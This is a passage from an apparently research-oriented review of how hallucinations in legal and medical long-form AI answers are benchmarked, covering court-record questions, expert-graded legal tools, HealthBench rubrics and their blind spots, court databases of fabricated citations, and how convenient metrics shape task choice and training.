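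A legal database records which court decided a case, so a program could flag a California case cited to a tenant in Texas if it were given the location of the dispute. It could not easily determine whether the answer wrongly applied the California rule or properly mentioned it as an argument that might persuade a Texas court.

### Questions made from case records

Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024), in *Large Legal Fictions*, used court records to write the questions as well as to check the answers. They drew 5,000 cases from each of three levels of the American federal courts: the district courts, the courts of appeals and the Supreme Court. They then joined each case to existing data, such as the name of the judge who wrote the opinion. A template turns one item of data into a question, and the item itself becomes the stored answer. For nine of the 14 question types, the hallucination rate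 is

H = answers that differ from the record / all questions

Refusals stay in the denominator but don't count as hallucinations.

This design favours very short answers. The prompts restrict the model to "affirm" or "reverse" for the outcome of an appeal, to a year for when a case was overruled, and to a first and last name for the judge. A program can compare these answers with a stored record, but it can't use that record to check three paragraphs on why the court affirmed, because the record doesn't contain the reasons.

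With three worked examples in the prompt, the rates ranged from 58% for GPT-4 to 88% for Llama 2. The models date from 2023, and the cases are a random sample that includes many obscure ones, so these figures are a poor guide to current models or to the cases lawyers usually discuss. The method is still attractive because it allowed Dahl and colleagues to run more than 800,000 queries.

Short answers also make guessing easier. Without examples in the prompt, GPT-3.5 confirmed that 99.9% of real district court cases existed, but in a separate test it also accepted 96.8% of invented ones as real. GPT-4 was wrong 44.9% of the time when judging whether two cases agreed with each other, slightly better than the 50% error rate expected from guessing.

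Refusals distort some hallucination rates. When asked to quote from an appeals court opinion, GPT-4 had a hallucination rate of only 0.1% because it declined 99.9% of the requests. When the prompt included worked examples, it declined 36.3% and its hallucination rate rose to 63.7%. These two figures add up to 100%, so it apparently quoted almost none of the opinions correctly.

The five other question types concern information the records don't contain, such as a case's central holding, which is the rule it establishes for later cases. Dahl and colleagues asked each question twice, with some randomness in the model's output and a two-sentence limit on answers, and used GPT-4 to check whether the two answers were consistent. On a sample of 100, GPT-4 agreed with two human coders about as well as they agreed with each other. When GPT-4 itself was asked for central holdings, its two answers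 conflicted in 60% of Supreme Court cases.

Dahl and colleagues call the share of contradictory answer pairs a lower bound on the hallucination rate, since a model can also give the same wrong answer twice. But one answer in a contradictory pair may be true, so if 60% of pairs conflict, it follows only that at least 30% of the individual answers are false. The 30% figure also assumes that every conflict is a real contradiction. In one published example, GPT-4 marked two answers as inconsistent because they described different legal issues, although a court can decide both in one case.

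### Open questions graded by experts

Dahl and colleagues expected that models with access to a legal database would soon answer the record questions correctly or at least hide their errors. Magesh and colleagues tested three such commercial tools, which retrieve legal documents and give them to a language model before it writes. They publicly registered their 202 questions before testing so that they couldn't choose questions based on the results.

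| Type of question | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| General legal research | 80 | What are the four factors of fair use in copyright? |
| Specific to a place or time | 70 | Can a private person sue under a certain section of the Voting Rights Act in the Eighth Circuit? |
| False premise | 22 | Which case allows a theft charge against a pedestrian for absorbing sunlight meant for solar panels? |
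| Factual recall | 30 | Who wrote the majority opinion in a named case? |

Coders first decided whether an answer was correct, incorrect or a refusal. One false statement made the whole answer incorrect. An answer with no false statements counted as correct even if it left out something relevant, so the scheme is mainly a measure of precision. For correct answers, the coders then judged whether the sources supported the main legal claims:

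- grounded: suitable sources support the claims;
- ungrounded: at least one main claim has no source;
- misgrounded: a cited source does not support its claim.

An answer counts as accurate if it is correct and grounded, incomplete if it is a refusal or ungrounded, and a hallucination if it is incorrect or misgrounded. A source must also be still valid law in the relevant jurisdiction, so accurately reporting an overruled case doesn't make an answer grounded.

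The evaluation took a lot of expert work. Magesh and colleagues wrote or adapted 162 of the questions, pasted the questions into the tools by hand, and graded about 800 answers from the three tools and GPT-4. A fourth coder, who had only the written instructions, regraded 48 answers and agreed with the original label on 41 of them (85.4%). Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, was 0.77 on a scale where 1 is perfect. That is good agreement for such complex material, but because the sample was small, the 85.4% has a margin of error of about 10 points either way.

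| Tool | Tested in 2024 | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | March–April | 65% | 18% | 17% | 219 words |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | May | 41–42% | 25% | 33% | 350 words |
| Ask Practical Law AI | March–April | 19–20% | 62% | about 18% | 175 words |

All three tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4 without a database. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI had similar hallucination rates, but Ask Practical Law AI gave far fewer complete answers. When incomplete answers are excluded, the hallucination rate is about 21% for Lexis+ AI, 44% for Westlaw's tool and 47% for Ask Practical Law AI.

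Westlaw's rate is higher partly because its answers are longer. A single error fails an answer, and a longer answer has more chances to contain one. If Lexis+ AI kept its error rate per word but wrote 350-word answers, about 26% of them would contain an error (1 − 0.83^(350/219)). On this rough estimate, length explains around half of the gap between the two tools.

LexisNexis disputed the results, saying that its own data suggested a much lower rate, according to Law360's *Nearly 1 In 5 Queries Cause Legal AI Tools To Hallucinate*. Different definitions of hallucination could explain part of the disagreement. LexisNexis had promised "hallucination-free" linked citations, and Magesh and colleagues point out that a tool could meet that standard by linking to *Brown v. Board of Education* in every answer.

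The scores describe products as they were in spring 2024. LexisNexis released a new version of its tool soon after the tests, and LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises caution because the study appears to cover older versions. The same article reports that in April 2026 a federal appeals court found errors in a brief prepared with CoCounsel, a newer Westlaw tool. This shows that the problem still occurs, but one brief is not enough to estimate how often. The legal results in *HalluHard* also suggest that search alone does not eliminate hallucinations.

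Labels for legal answers can also become outdated when the law changes. Ask Practical Law AI generated an answer stating that the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, allows a ban on gun purchases by people under domestic violence restraining orders. Magesh and colleagues counted this as a hallucination because that court had struck down a federal ban on possession. The Supreme Court reversed the decision on 21 June 2024, less than three weeks after the date of their preprint. Anyone who reuses the old label could mark a correct answer as wrong.

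### One question under both methods

One question in Magesh and colleagues' set is "When does the undue burden standard apply in abortion cases?" The Supreme Court set that standard in *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* in 1992 and overruled *Casey* in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* in 2022. A tool might reply that the standard applies to restrictions on abortion before a fetus is viable, and cite *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*. This answer is invented but follows a real one from Lexis+ AI, which relied on a description of *Casey* in *Reynolds*.

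| Check | Automatic check of records | Expert coder |
|---|---|---|
| Does *Reynolds* exist? | Accepts | Accepts |
| Is *Reynolds* still valid? | Accepts, since no court has overturned it | Accepts, but also asks which rule the answer takes from it |
| Does *Reynolds* discuss the standard? | Accepts, if the program searches the text | Accepts, but notes that the passage describes *Casey* |
| Is the stated rule current federal law? | Cannot decide, since no record contains the rule | Rejects, because *Dobbs* overruled *Casey* |
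| Result | No error found | Incorrect, so a hallucination |

Dahl and colleagues' method would turn the records into separate questions, such as the year in which the Supreme Court overruled *Casey*, rather than grade this answer. A model could reply "2022", match the record, and still write the outdated answer above, because it can know the date without applying the consequences of the ruling.

An expert's verdict depends on how the expert reads the question. A state court may keep an undue burden test under its own constitution, so an answer that applies the test and is wrong under federal law could be right for a user in that state. The expert has to decide whether the user meant federal law. A benchmark could prevent this ambiguity by naming the jurisdiction in the question.

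### Benchmarks for advice, analysis and briefs

Magesh and colleagues did not test the drafting of legal memoranda, and described benchmarking such work as an open problem. Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026 mostly assess it with rubrics or rating scales.

*LexRubric* (2026) has 12,337 criteria for open-ended legal tasks, an average of 19 per task, which implies about 650 tasks. Each task goes through three rounds of annotation, each by a different legal expert who is paid $44.10 to $73.50. A reference answer and rubric for one task therefore cost $132 to $221, compared with about $4 to check a biography. The whole set would have cost roughly $86,000 to $143,000. Only 32% of the criteria fall under legal accuracy; others cover areas such as reasoning and key facts.

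*PLawBench* (2026) also uses rubrics to score advice to the public, case analysis and document drafting. Its totals imply about 26 advice tasks, 780 case analyses and 39 drafting tasks. Drafting is closest to what people usually mean by legal writing, but it makes up less than 5% of the tasks.

Other benchmarks vary in what they reward. *ExpertLongBench* (2025) uses checklists to grade long answers in several professions. One of its prompts asks the model to review a case from transcripts as an appellate lawyer would, and includes the complete grading checklist, so the model has a list of what to cover. For summaries of arguments, *BriefMe* (2025) gave annotators a five-point scale whose top score requires clear and persuasive language. That suits a brief, which is meant to persuade a judge, but a persuasive summary can still be based on a misreading of a case.

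*NitiBench+* (2026) grades answers to Thai legal questions with a ten-point scale that the Thai Bar Council issued in 2014 for human examinees. A judge model receives the scale with each answer and considers the conclusion and the reasoning together:

| Reasoning | Conclusion matches the reference answer | Conclusion differs |
|---|---|---|
| Unusable | 0–1 | 0 |
| Somewhat acceptable | 2–5 | 1–2 |
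| Acceptable | 5–6 | – |
| Good | 7–8 | 2–4 |
| Very good | 9–10 | – |

When a legal benchmark grades reasoning, a well-argued wrong answer can score higher than a right answer with worthless reasoning. This method is closer to how lawyers judge a memorandum than counting true claims would be. It is also harder for the judge model, which has to distinguish good reasoning from reasoning that only sounds good.

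Graders can use rubrics and scales to credit good reasoning, but these can't cover every case a model might cite, so each citation still needs a separate check.

### What courts notice

Damien Charlotin, a French legal researcher, maintains a public database of court decisions on hallucinated material in legal documents. In *AI Hallucination Cases*, he says he includes decisions in which a court found or implied that a party relied on such material, and generally leaves out mere allegations. The total was 712 in late December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), and 2,184 by 12 October 2026, according to Vaquill AI (2026).

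Invented cases are the most common error in the database. When it held about 1,800 decisions, Blaze News' *Thousands of lawyers caught using AI* (2026) reported about 1,500 instances of fabricated case law, 750 of misrepresented case law and 500 of false quotations, but only about 30 of outdated advice and 15 of repealed laws. These figures are second-hand and rounded, and the categories overlap because one filing can contain several errors.

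Outdated rules were much more prominent in Magesh and colleagues' study. Authority that did not apply, because a court had overruled it or it came from the wrong court, statute or jurisdiction, contributed to 23% to 38% of hallucinations, depending on the tool. Part of the difference probably comes from the tools. According to The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026), people in the database mostly used ordinary chatbots, which can invent a case more easily than a tool linked to a legal database.

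The rest may come from what judges can easily detect. A judge who looks up a citation and finds nothing has clear evidence of a fabrication. Quotations are also fairly easy to check. In May 2026, a federal judge in Louisiana sanctioned a lawyer over seven quotations that were either missing from the cited decisions or misrepresented. An outdated rule or a strained reading of a real case looks like ordinary bad lawyering, so a judge has less reason to suspect AI.

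The database can't give an error rate because nobody knows how many filings people wrote with AI, and courts record only some of the errors. The Volokh Conspiracy's *In One Day (Mar. 31), 17 U.S. Court Decisions* (2026) notes that many hallucinations go unnoticed, that judges often don't mention those they find, and that most decisions come from state trial courts and are hard to find online. For a given period,

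recorded cases = filings written with AI × share with hallucinations × share that courts record

The same number of recorded cases can result from different error rates. For example, 1,500 cases could come from 100,000 such filings if 3% contained hallucinations and courts recorded half of those. They could also come from a million filings if 1.5% contained hallucinations and courts recorded a tenth of those. For the same reason, the threefold rise since December 2025 could come from wider use of AI or more alert judges, even if the tools became more accurate. A lawyer or litigant has also usually handled the filing and may have corrected some errors, so even a complete record would measure errors in the filings, not in the models' original answers.

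## Medical writing

A model may explain what type 2 diabetes is, advise a particular patient whether to change her insulin dose, or summarise her hospital record for the next doctor. A checker needs a different reference source for each task.

| Task | Reference source | Errors it can expose | Errors it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining a condition | Textbooks, reviews and guidelines | False statements about causes, symptoms and usual treatments | Missing warnings, unless somebody has listed them beforehand |
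| Advising a particular patient | Guidelines and the patient's record | A drug that the guideline rules out for people with her kidney disease | A poor choice between two treatments that the guideline allows |
| Summarising a clinical record | The record, or a transcript of the consultation | An invented symptom, a changed dose, a missing allergy | Mistakes already in the record |

### Atomic claims in biomedical answers

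Seo, Lim and colleagues (2024) applied FActScore's method to biomedicine in *DAHL*. They took 2,519 research papers from PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical journals, and had GPT-4 write possible exam questions from each. They then removed questions that make sense only with the paper at hand, such as those that mention "this study", which left 8,573 questions in 29 categories.

GPT-4o splits the answers into atomic claims, and a Perplexity model with access to online documents labels each claim true or false. This model receives only the claim, so the grading does not use the paper the question is based on.

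If the checker labels even one claim "unknown", the whole answer is left out of the score. One such claim was "This patient is not aware of the procedure", which nobody could check without knowing the patient. Longer answers are more likely to contain an uncheckable claim. If those answers also contain more errors, leaving them out makes a model look more accurate than it is.

To test the checker, two annotators split 99 answers into claims themselves and looked the claims up in biomedical sources. Their scores had a correlation of 0.55 with the automatic ones, which Seo and colleagues call moderate to strong. At that level, the automatic score accounts for only about 30% of the variation in the human score (0.55²), which is too little to rely on for a single answer.

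The evidence for the splitting step is even weaker. The numbers of claims that GPT-4o and a human annotator produced did not differ significantly in a statistical test, but the claims themselves could still have differed.

The model scores date from 2024 and are now outdated. GPT-4o scored 93.7%, Qwen-2 72B 90.0% and MPT 7B 73.6%. The open models had not been trained to follow instructions, so they were not the versions people ordinarily used as chatbots. One sample answer describes 215,077 births at an unnamed hospital, a figure that a web search could hardly confirm or refute.

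### Statements that an answer must contain

DAHL measures only precision, so an answer's score doesn't drop if it leaves out a warning. Manes, Ronn and colleagues (2024) addressed this in *K-QA* with lists of statements that physicians prepared in advance. They collected 1,212 questions that patients asked on K Health, an online clinical service. Physicians answered 201 of them and broke their answers into 1,589 statements. They marked 892 as "must have" (crucial to tell the patient) and the other 697 as "nice to have".

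A language model compares each new answer with the list. The two measures are

comprehensiveness = must-have statements that the answer conveys / all must-have statements

hallucinations = number of statements on the list, of either kind, that the answer contradicts

One of their sample questions is "What's good for muscular pain?" They suggest that a good answer also tells the patient to seek medical attention for numbness or tingling in the limbs. An answer that accurately describes three painkillers but omits this advice would have 100% precision. If the advice is one of four must-have statements, the answer's comprehensiveness would be at most 75%. Omitting it lowers that score only as much as omitting any other must-have statement would.

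The lists also catch some dangerous false statements. A physician had written that combining Buspar and Zoloft, which treat anxiety and depression, may increase the risk of serotonin syndrome, a potentially serious drug reaction. A model answered that they had no known major interactions. Manes and colleagues attribute the error partly to gaps in public medical sources, since the model apparently treated the lack of a warning as evidence of safety.

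But as with GAMUT's rubrics, a made-up statement doesn't affect the score if it doesn't contradict anything on the list. Manes and colleagues' claim that the metric discourages "any sort of false medical statements" is therefore too strong.

GPT-4's answers included 57.5% of the must-have statements, or 67.7% when the prompt contained worked examples. Google's Bard included only 62.5%, even though its answers averaged 242 words, nearly three times the length of the physicians' answers. GPT-3.5 with worked examples and retrieved medical pages contradicted the fewest statements, roughly 30 of the 1,589, or about 2%.

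Preparing the lists took a good deal of physicians' time:

| Step | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Write and review 201 answers | about 400 | about $26,000 |
| Split them into statements | about 30 | about $2,000 |
| Sort the statements by importance | about 20 | about $1,500 |
| Total per answer | 2.2 | about $147 |

A human check of one biography cost about $4. Comparing K-QA with that figure is somewhat unfair to K-QA, because researchers pay for a list once and can then use it to grade any number of models. Using a model to grade K-QA answers also looks reasonable. Three physicians judged whether answers conveyed or contradicted 402 statements, and each pair of them agreed on 83.2%. GPT-4 agreed with the physicians' majority judgment on 83.0%.

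Most of the cost was for writing the answers. *OLAPH* (Jeong, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) reduced it by using GPT-4. Its benchmark, MedLFQA, combines K-QA with three other sets of patients' questions, for a total of 4,948. GPT-4 wrote the reference answers to about four in five of them, and also split answers into must-have and nice-to-have statements.

Three medical experts compared GPT-4's answers with those of the K-QA physicians. They judged GPT-4's answers better in several respects, including fewer omissions of important information. This is good evidence that GPT-4 wrote usable answers, but its lists average only 2.4 must-have statements, compared with 4.4 for the K-QA questions that physicians answered. A shorter list offers fewer chances to catch an omission. And if GPT-4 omits a warning from a reference answer, the benchmark does not penalize any model for omitting the same warning.

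### HealthBench

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, consists of 5,000 realistic health conversations. Physicians wrote a separate rubric for each, and its criteria carry between −10 and 10 points. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, quote two of the criteria. An answer gains 7 points if it "states that antibiotics do not treat viral infections", and loses 8 if it recommends a double dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, after a missed one. GPT-4.1 reads the answer and decides which criteria it meets. The score is

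score = total points of the criteria met / largest possible total

Rubrics can cover more than K-QA's statements do. Some HealthBench criteria concern whether the model asks for missing information, refers emergencies to hospital or expresses uncertainty. In the 3,474 conversations that Agnoli and colleagues graded, the median rubric had 12 criteria, and about 30% of all criteria described content to avoid.

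To test the grader, OpenAI collected physicians' verdicts on whether answers met certain criteria. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 of these verdicts from 186 physicians. Usually two physicians judged each criterion for a given answer, and they disagreed in 22.5% of cases.

Agnoli and colleagues repeated OpenAI's comparison on 3,000 examples. GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians slightly better (a macro F1 of 0.707) than physicians agreed with one another (0.681). By that standard the model can stand in for another physician, but the standard is low. Physicians agreed on about 78% of cases, but they marked 77% of criteria as met, and two physicians answering at random at that rate would agree on 65%. The physicians' verdicts also cover only 34 criteria that many conversations share, so they provide little evidence of how well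 GPT-4.1 judges the specific facts in most rubrics.

Differences between individual physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in the verdicts, so disagreement did not come mainly from some graders being stricter than others. The odds of disagreement were 2.55 times as high when a conversation lacked information or was ambiguously worded, but real medical uncertainty made no difference. Writers of test conversations might therefore reduce disagreement by adding context. However, Borgohain and Mariathas found that missing information and ambiguous wording explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, and most of the variation remains unexplained.

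In 2026 OpenAI added HealthBench Professional, which has 525 cases based on clinicians' questions, according to the healthcare AI benchmark *InclusionMed* (2026). The cases cover consultations, documentation and medical research, according to *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks* (Becker's Physician Leadership). The benchmark adjusts scores for length, so a model gains less by writing more.

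### A high score with an invented fact

The rubric below is for a patient who takes warfarin and forgot yesterday's dose. The last criterion is the one from HealthBench; the others are invented.

| Criterion | Points | Does the answer meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Says to skip the missed dose and take today's usual one | +8 | Yes |
| Says to tell the clinic about the missed dose | +5 | Yes |
| Lists signs of bleeding or a clot that need urgent care | +7 | Yes |
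| Recommends a double dose | −8 | No |

The answer scores 20/20. It would still score 20/20 if it also claimed that ibuprofen is the safest painkiller to take with warfarin, because the question was about a missed dose and no criterion covers painkillers. That claim is false and dangerous, since ibuprofen raises the risk of bleeding.

Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, tested how often a grader misses medical errors. They had OpenAI's o3 answer 500 HealthBench questions, then used other models to insert one medical error at a time, chosen from 13 types. The same grader scored the original and altered answers. The two most often tied on HealthBench, HealthBench Professional and LiveMedBench. In one example, a hundredfold overdose left the score almost unchanged.

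The measure was a paired version of AUROC, the share of pairs in which the original answer scored higher, counting each tie as half. HealthBench scored 0.599. HealthBench Professional was close to the 0.5 expected from guessing, probably in part because it has about two criteria per question, while HealthBench has eleven.

Twelve reviewers, including five doctors and a clinical pharmacist, examined 117 pairs of answers, with two reviewers per pair. In 80.3% of their judgements, the inserted error would have changed the diagnosis or treatment. Wrong doses and wrong numerical thresholds were among the errors that reviewers most clearly considered harmful and that the rubrics detected worst. Farrow and colleagues did not verify that the original answers were free of errors, and inserted errors may differ from natural ones. Their result therefore measures how sensitive the rubrics are, not how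 many high-scoring answers contain a dangerous error.

*Baichuan-M3* (2026) reports a similar result for naturally written answers. When one version of this Chinese medical model was trained to make fewer false claims, the share of claims refuted by the developers' web-based checker fell from 4.68% to 2.45%, but the HealthBench score also fell, from 66.2 to 65.1. Choosing between the two versions by HealthBench score alone would therefore favor the one with nearly twice the share of refuted claims.

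Checking citations does not solve the problem either. Agnoli and colleagues put HealthBench questions to Google and graded its AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries above the search results. They estimate that the cited pages supported 56.7% of the statements with citations. One Overview included an instruction for a parent to keep a child awake after a bump on the head, but none of the cited pages contained it. An Overview's accuracy under the physicians' rubrics was unrelated to whether its sources supported its statements.

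Farrow and colleagues tried adding a web search by running a simplified version of SAFE on 380 pairs whose rubric scores had tied. It identified the inserted error as a claim in 88.7% of cases and rejected it in 87.5% of those, so it caught about 78% of the errors that the rubrics had missed. However, it also rejected claims in 55.3% of the original answers, and nobody established which of those claims were false. Rubrics and claim checks complement each other, since a web search can't detect a missing warning, but a search with so many possible false alarms is not yet reliable enough for scoring.

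Human readers overlook medical errors too. In *Beyond Majority Vote*, Cecil and Freedman (2026) collected 541 chatbot answers about cystic fibrosis and children's infections. Medical professionals, students and AI researchers marked errors section by section, and GPT-5 looked for more. Medical experts then reviewed 834 sections, nearly all of them disputed. In about 70% of comparisons, an earlier annotator had found no error where the expert found one. This suggests that a medical dataset with one annotator per answer undercounts errors, although the figure is not the miss rate for ordinary text, because the experts saw only sections already suspected of containing errors.

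The experts' verdicts were open to dispute. Two experts reviewed the same section in 114 cases and agreed in 81% of them, almost always that the section contained an error. Because most verdicts were that there was an error, chance alone would have produced nearly as much agreement (agreement beyond chance was 0.05 on a scale where 1 is perfect).

### Clinical records and notes

A summary of a clinical record, like a summary of a news article, can be checked against its source. A checker can compare each sentence with the record to find errors such as an invented symptom or a left knee reported as the right. To find omissions, such as a missing penicillin allergy, it also needs a list of what the summary should contain.

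The patient's record can also mislead the checker. It may list a drug in March and show in June that the doctor stopped it. If a summary says the patient takes the drug, the March entry supports the statement, but it is out of date, like a legal answer that cites an overruled case.

Clinicians also have to decide which errors matter. Farrow and colleagues took their definition of a serious error, one that changes diagnosis or treatment, from a 2025 study of medical summaries by Asgari and colleagues. The definition is sensible for a single decision but may be too narrow for a medical record, because an invented allergy may change nothing today and still deprive the patient of the best antibiotic five years later.

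Two other benchmarks cover part of the problem. MEDEC, from 2025, tests how well models detect and correct errors in clinical notes, not how often they make errors when writing notes. PhysicianBench, described in *InclusionMed*, has 100 cases in which an AI agent works with electronic health records. A program checks the state of the record, such as whether the agent ordered a blood test. The benchmark uses rubrics to assess the reasoning and written documentation, and these have the blind spots that Farrow and colleagues found in other rubrics.

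Real records would make better test material, but researchers can seldom publish them. Jeong and colleagues say usable medical data are scarce partly because identifying details must be removed. Without shared records, one team can't easily reuse another's labels.

### Guidelines as a reference source

Clinical guidelines are official recommendations on how to diagnose and treat a condition. They are a good basis for a benchmark because a respected body has reviewed the evidence and a grader can cite the exact passage. *GAPS* (2025), which generates its rubrics from guidelines, criticises HealthBench for not formally linking its criteria to medical evidence.

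In practice, physicians' criteria and guidelines mostly coincide. *Position* (2026), a paper on treatment outcomes in medical AI, compares the 1,135 criteria in HealthBench Professional with guidelines. Of these, 150 concern matters such as formatting. The remaining 985 divide as follows:

| Relation to the guideline | Criteria | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A passage supports the criterion | 881 | 89% |
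| The guideline does not mention it | 67 | 7% |
| The guideline contradicts it | 28 | 3% |
| The guideline says that evidence or consensus is lacking | 9 | 1% |

A language model did the matching, so the counts are approximate. In the 28 contradicted cases, a model that follows the guideline could lose points. The physician may have made a mistake, the guideline may be out of date, or the case may be a justified exception, and the count alone doesn't show which.

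Guidelines also differ between countries. Suppose one country recommends a blood pressure below 130/80 and another below 135/85, the same change that Farrow and colleagues use as an example of an inserted error. An answer that is right in the second country would fail a check against the first country's guideline, so a benchmark has to specify the patient's country. *ClinConsensus* (2026) presents 2,500 cases with 30 criteria each, written for Chinese clinical practice, and notes that HealthBench covers no guidelines specific to China.

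The medical questions in *HalluHard* come from guidelines published before 2023, and newer versions may have replaced some of those guidelines. Recording which edition each criterion is based on would let researchers find and update criteria when a guideline changes.

Much of a guideline's value lies in how strongly it recommends something. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) uses criteria that 14 clinicians from seven Chinese hospitals prepared and audited. The clinicians linked each medical criterion to at least one source and matched its wording to the certainty of the evidence, so that "suggestive of" and "diagnostic of" count as different claims. A checker that accepts any passage on the same subject as support could miss claims that a model states with too much certainty.

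*MedProbeBench* (2026) uses World Health Organization guidelines as model answers, but only 42.92% of the claims in those guidelines have a citation. Definitions and descriptions usually have none. A citation check that treated every uncited claim as unsupported would therefore reject more than half of the guidelines' claims.

The right answer can also depend on the individual patient. Three guidelines may recommend incompatible treatments for an 84-year-old with heart failure, failing kidneys and a history of falls, and she may care more about staying at home than about living longer. K-QA leaves out questions that depend on the patient's history, such as whether an allergic reaction could be related to the patient's age. HealthBench includes conversations in which the model should first ask for such details, and the physicians disagreed most often on these, in 30% of cases.

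## How available metrics steer the choice of tasks

A researcher with a new way to reduce hallucinations needs scores for thousands of answers. She could pay physicians to prepare questions and checklists, which cost about $147 per answer for K-QA, or she could ask her model for biographies and run FActScore on them. Many researchers would presumably choose biographies. It is harder to show that the metric caused the choice, because most papers barely explain their choice of task, and nobody can observe what the researchers would have done if other metrics had existed.

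### Reasons that researchers give

In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) wanted to train models to follow instructions without inventing more facts. They began with a pilot study on biographies because factuality is the only goal in that task, whereas ordinary requests also call for helpfulness and safety. Evaluation is also "relatively easy", for the reasons that Min and colleagues had given. In *Factuality on Demand*, Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) also chose biographies, because the task requires both knowledge and detail and "comes with an automatic metric".

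A metric can also limit which subjects a task includes. FActScore checks text against a given Wikipedia article, and Tian and colleagues give this as their reason for using only people and medical conditions that have Wikipedia articles. They add that they had to propose both tasks themselves because few benchmarks for long answers existed in 2023. Although this left them free to design the tasks, they designed them to fit the metric.

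Training prompts go through the same kind of selection. For *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen and colleagues started with real conversations from WildChat and kept those with verifiable facts in the answers. They then dropped every prompt for which they could retrieve fewer than three web pages, because checks based on sparse evidence are often unreliable. The model therefore gets little practice on subjects the web barely covers, which are probably the ones it is most likely to invent things about.

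Benchmarks exclude some tasks for reasons other than convenience. Ravichander and colleagues left creative and subjective tasks out of HALoGEN, but invented details in a story aren't hallucinations. Legal memoranda and literature reviews are harder cases, because they contain many important facts and there is no easy way to check them.

### Biographies in recent papers

Some recent papers cite one kind of writing as motivation but test another. Gong and colleagues mention medicine and law as settings where answers must be highly factual, but they test only on biographies. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* opens with medical diagnosis and legal research, but its two case studies are biographies and mathematical problems, which researchers can score without doctors or lawyers.

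Researchers even tend to reuse the same names. Lin and colleagues trained on 500 people and tested on 183, as did Gong and colleagues, and these are the sizes of the two sets of names in the original FActScore study. *SeSE* (2025), a paper on estimating a model's uncertainty, built four new datasets because none existed with detailed labels for long answers by DeepSeek-V3.1 and Gemini 3 Flash. But it took the subjects from FActScore and from PopQA, a set of short questions that includes many obscure subjects. It reports hallucination rates of 28% for DeepSeek and 25% for Gemini, so the task is still hard enough to be useful, at least with obscure subjects.

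*FactSelfCheck* (2025), which detects hallucinations by comparing several answers to the same prompt, also reports that suitable datasets of long passages were hard to obtain, and it introduces one of its own. *Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* uses biographies of computer scientists, repeating a 2023 experiment by Du and colleagues, who had collected their own facts about each person. The appeal of biographies therefore extends beyond FActScore, although this experiment also reuses an existing checklist.

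These papers are examples, so they can't show what share of the field uses biographies. Two surveys come closest to a count, but neither gives a figure for biographies. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) compares public datasets for detecting and reducing hallucinations and finds that question answering and summarisation predominate. *Hallucination to Truth* (2025) lists 72 datasets for fact-checking research, 48 of which serve to reduce hallucinations, but it groups them by their use in checking, not by kind of writing. The evidence supports only the claim that biographies are a standard test in papers on training models to write accurate long answers, a much smaller field than hallucination research as a whole.

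### A benchmark made of existing labels

The supply of labels determined the mix of tasks in *SHAM-Bench* (Huang and Lane, 2026), which tests detectors that mark the exact words a model has invented. Huang and Lane combined all six datasets they could find in which people had marked such words, then sorted the 6,461 answers into six tasks. The table gives each task's share of the answers and the F1 scores of two detectors. One is a Llama 2 model trained on RAGTruth, one of the six datasets. The other is GPT-5 mini with a written instruction and no special training.

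| Task | Share of answers | Detector trained on RAGTruth | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarisation | 56.3% | 0.469 | 0.495 |
| Text from structured data | 13.9% | 0.654 | 0.528 |
| Questions with a supplied document | 13.5% | 0.865 | 0.603 |
| Translation | 7.4% | 0.398 | 0.435 |
| Questions without a document | 6.4% | 0.367 | 0.402 |
| Biographies | 2.4% | 0.354 | 0.525 |
| Average of the six tasks | | 0.518 | 0.498 |

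Biographies are the smallest group, with 152 answers, because marking individual words takes more work than scoring a list of claims, and only one dataset included such marks. No task covers legal, medical or scientific writing. Summaries and translations from a 2021 dataset make up 38% of the answers, and the systems that produced them predate today's chatbots.

Even the ranking of detectors depends on which tasks have labels. The trained detector has the higher average across all six tasks, but two of them consist entirely of answers from RAGTruth. On the other four, it averages 0.397 and GPT-5 mini averages 0.464. Huang and Lane point out this split and recommend prompted models for general use.

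### Metrics as training signals

Once a program can score an answer, developers can also use the score to train a model. Tian and colleagues did this with FActScore in 2023. They had a model write ten short biographies of each person and scored them all. For every pair of biographies of the same person, they marked the one with the higher score as the preferred answer. Ten biographies make 45 pairs, so 296 people yield up to 13,320 preferences without anyone reading a biography.

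The model then learns from the pairs by direct preference optimisation. Let w be the preferred answer and l the other one, let P be the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, and let P₀ be the probability it gave before training. For each pair, training reduces

loss = −log σ(β × [log(P(w) / P₀(w)) − log(P(l) / P₀(l))])

where σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β is a constant. The loss falls as the preferred answer becomes more likely, relative to where it started, than the other one. Nothing in the formula refers to truth. The model learns whatever distinguishes high-scoring answers from low-scoring ones.

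Tian and colleagues therefore checked whether people also saw an improvement. Online workers counted the errors in answers from a small Llama model before and after training:

| | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, human raters | 58.2% | 84.6% | 26.4 points |
| Biographies, FActScore | 66.9% | 92.1% | 25.2 points |
| Medical answers, human raters | 66.2% | 83.8% | 17.6 points |
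| Medical answers, FActScore | 53.4% | 80.6% | 27.2 points |

The trained models improved on both the automatic metric and human ratings. The two agree closely on biographies, but on medical answers the metric shows an improvement about ten points larger than the human ratings do. The raters also worked from the same Wikipedia article as the program, so they were not an independent check on what Wikipedia omits. Training also changed the writing in ways the metric doesn't measure. The models wrote simpler sentences in a less conversational tone, and in one biography the facts were accurate but no longer in chronological order.

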